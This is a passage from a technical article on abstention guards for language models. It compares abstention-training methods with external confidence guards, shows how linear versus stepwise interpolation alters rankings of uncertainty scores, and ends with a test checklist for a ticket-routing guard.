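Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong and a guard releases 70 answers. If 20 of the 30 withheld answers were wrong, 10 of the 70 released answers are wrong, a selective risk of 14%. A trained model that withheld equally well, but also corrected 5 more of the released answers than it made wrong, would have 5 errors left, or 7%. Training would then seem to have improved abstention, although it had improved only the answers.

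This is largely what happened with TruthRL, which rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones more than abstentions. The tests used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. Of the answers TruthRL withheld, 84.3% would have been wrong, compared with 84.6% for an external guard using semantic entropy on the original model. TruthRL still had the lower risk because its answers were also better.

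Zhang and colleagues therefore trained each model only to answer correctly and added an external guard. The table gives the average selective risk when a correctness probe provides the guard's score. Each row uses the abstention-trained model's coverage, so figures in different rows aren't comparable.

| Abstention training method | Trained to abstain | Original model with guard | Accuracy-trained model with guard |
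|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, standard reward | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The lead over TruthRL is small and comes from one model. Averaged over three versions of its reward, the combination's risk was 5.1 percentage points lower than TruthRL's on Qwen3-8B, but 0.3 points higher on the other two models.

The clearer advantage of an external guard is that it gives control over coverage. Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, and its coverage varied by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings. Changing an external guard's coverage takes only a new threshold. Accuracy training weakened some of the models' own confidence signals, especially in Llama, so a team that fine-tunes its model also has to refit the guard's score. Users of a hosted model can't train it, but the second column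 of figures suggests that a guard alone is already competitive with two of the three methods.

### How ties and interpolation change the ranking

Some scores have few distinct values, such as Qwen3-32B's eight stated confidence values on the film reviews or the agreement among four samples. These scores leave gaps in the curve, and the way an evaluator fills them can decide which method scores best. Merdjanovska and colleagues scored five methods by the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of answers rejected, where higher is better, and averaged the results over four classification datasets. They filled the gaps both by linear interpolation, which draws a straight line between neighbouring points, and by stepwise interpolation, which holds the accuracy constant until the next threshold that the guard can use.

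| Score | Linear | Rank | Stepwise | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 0.808 | 1 | 0.683 | 5 |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 2 | 0.713 | 4 |
| Stated confidence, two guesses | 0.757 | 3 | 0.731 | 2 |
| Stated confidence, averaged over samples | 0.741 | 4 | 0.734 | 1 |
| Probability of the label token | 0.723 | 5 | 0.723 | 3 |

The ten tickets show how a score can lose so much. Suppose four samples agree completely on eight tickets, six of which are right, and disagree on the other two, one of which is right. Accuracy is 70% if the guard rejects nothing and 75% if it rejects the two disputed tickets. The guard can't rank the remaining eight, but by convention the curve ends at 100% accuracy when the guard rejects everything. Linear interpolation draws a straight line from 75% to that point, for an area of 0.845. Stepwise interpolation stays at 75%, for an area of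 0.740. Linear interpolation scores higher because it counts accuracy gains that no threshold can achieve.

A guard can reach a point between two real thresholds by releasing a random subset of the tied cases, so a straight line between them does little harm. The long line to the end of the curve is the problem, because rejecting tied answers at random leaves their accuracy at 75% on average. Stepwise interpolation is therefore safer.

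Other evidence supports the lower figure for repeated samples. Their AUROC was 0.573, close to chance, and random numbers got an area of 0.652. Merdjanovska and colleagues found linear interpolation in the published code of several earlier studies, so rankings that favour repeated sampling are worth rechecking. Weighting the written digits by their probabilities gave finer thresholds on the film reviews and scored 0.736 with the stepwise calculation, slightly above all five methods in the table.

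### A test checklist

The table lists tests for a finished guard, using the ticket router as an example. They all use the production prompt, and a team should repeat them after any change to the model, the prompt or the options.

| Test | What to record |
|---|---|
| Ordinary tickets, right department listed | Coverage, selective risk and right answers withheld |
| Easy missing answers, such as job applications | Share released |
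| Hard missing answers, with the right department removed and plausible ones left | Share released, after a check by hand that no other department fits |
| Tickets that two departments could handle, and duplicate options | Share withheld although the pick was acceptable |
| Tickets with a false or outdated summary at the top | Errors released |
| The same tickets sent twice | Share on which the guard's decision changes |
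| All wrong answers with a top probability above 0.90 | Number, and whether they cluster in one type of ticket |
| Random withholding and plain top probability, at the same coverage | Difference in selective risk |
| Distinct values of the score | Number, and the largest jump in coverage between thresholds |
| Untouched tickets at the chosen threshold | Target, actual error rate, its upper bound and the number released |

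Easy and hard missing answers need separate rows because their average depends on the mix. Suppose a guard releases 5% of the easy cases and 60% of the hard ones. Its overall release rate would be 16% in a test with 40 easy cases and 10 hard ones, but 38% in a test with 20 easy and 30 hard. A team that tested only with job applications would measure 5%, and would discover the 60% rate only after complaints had been misrouted.
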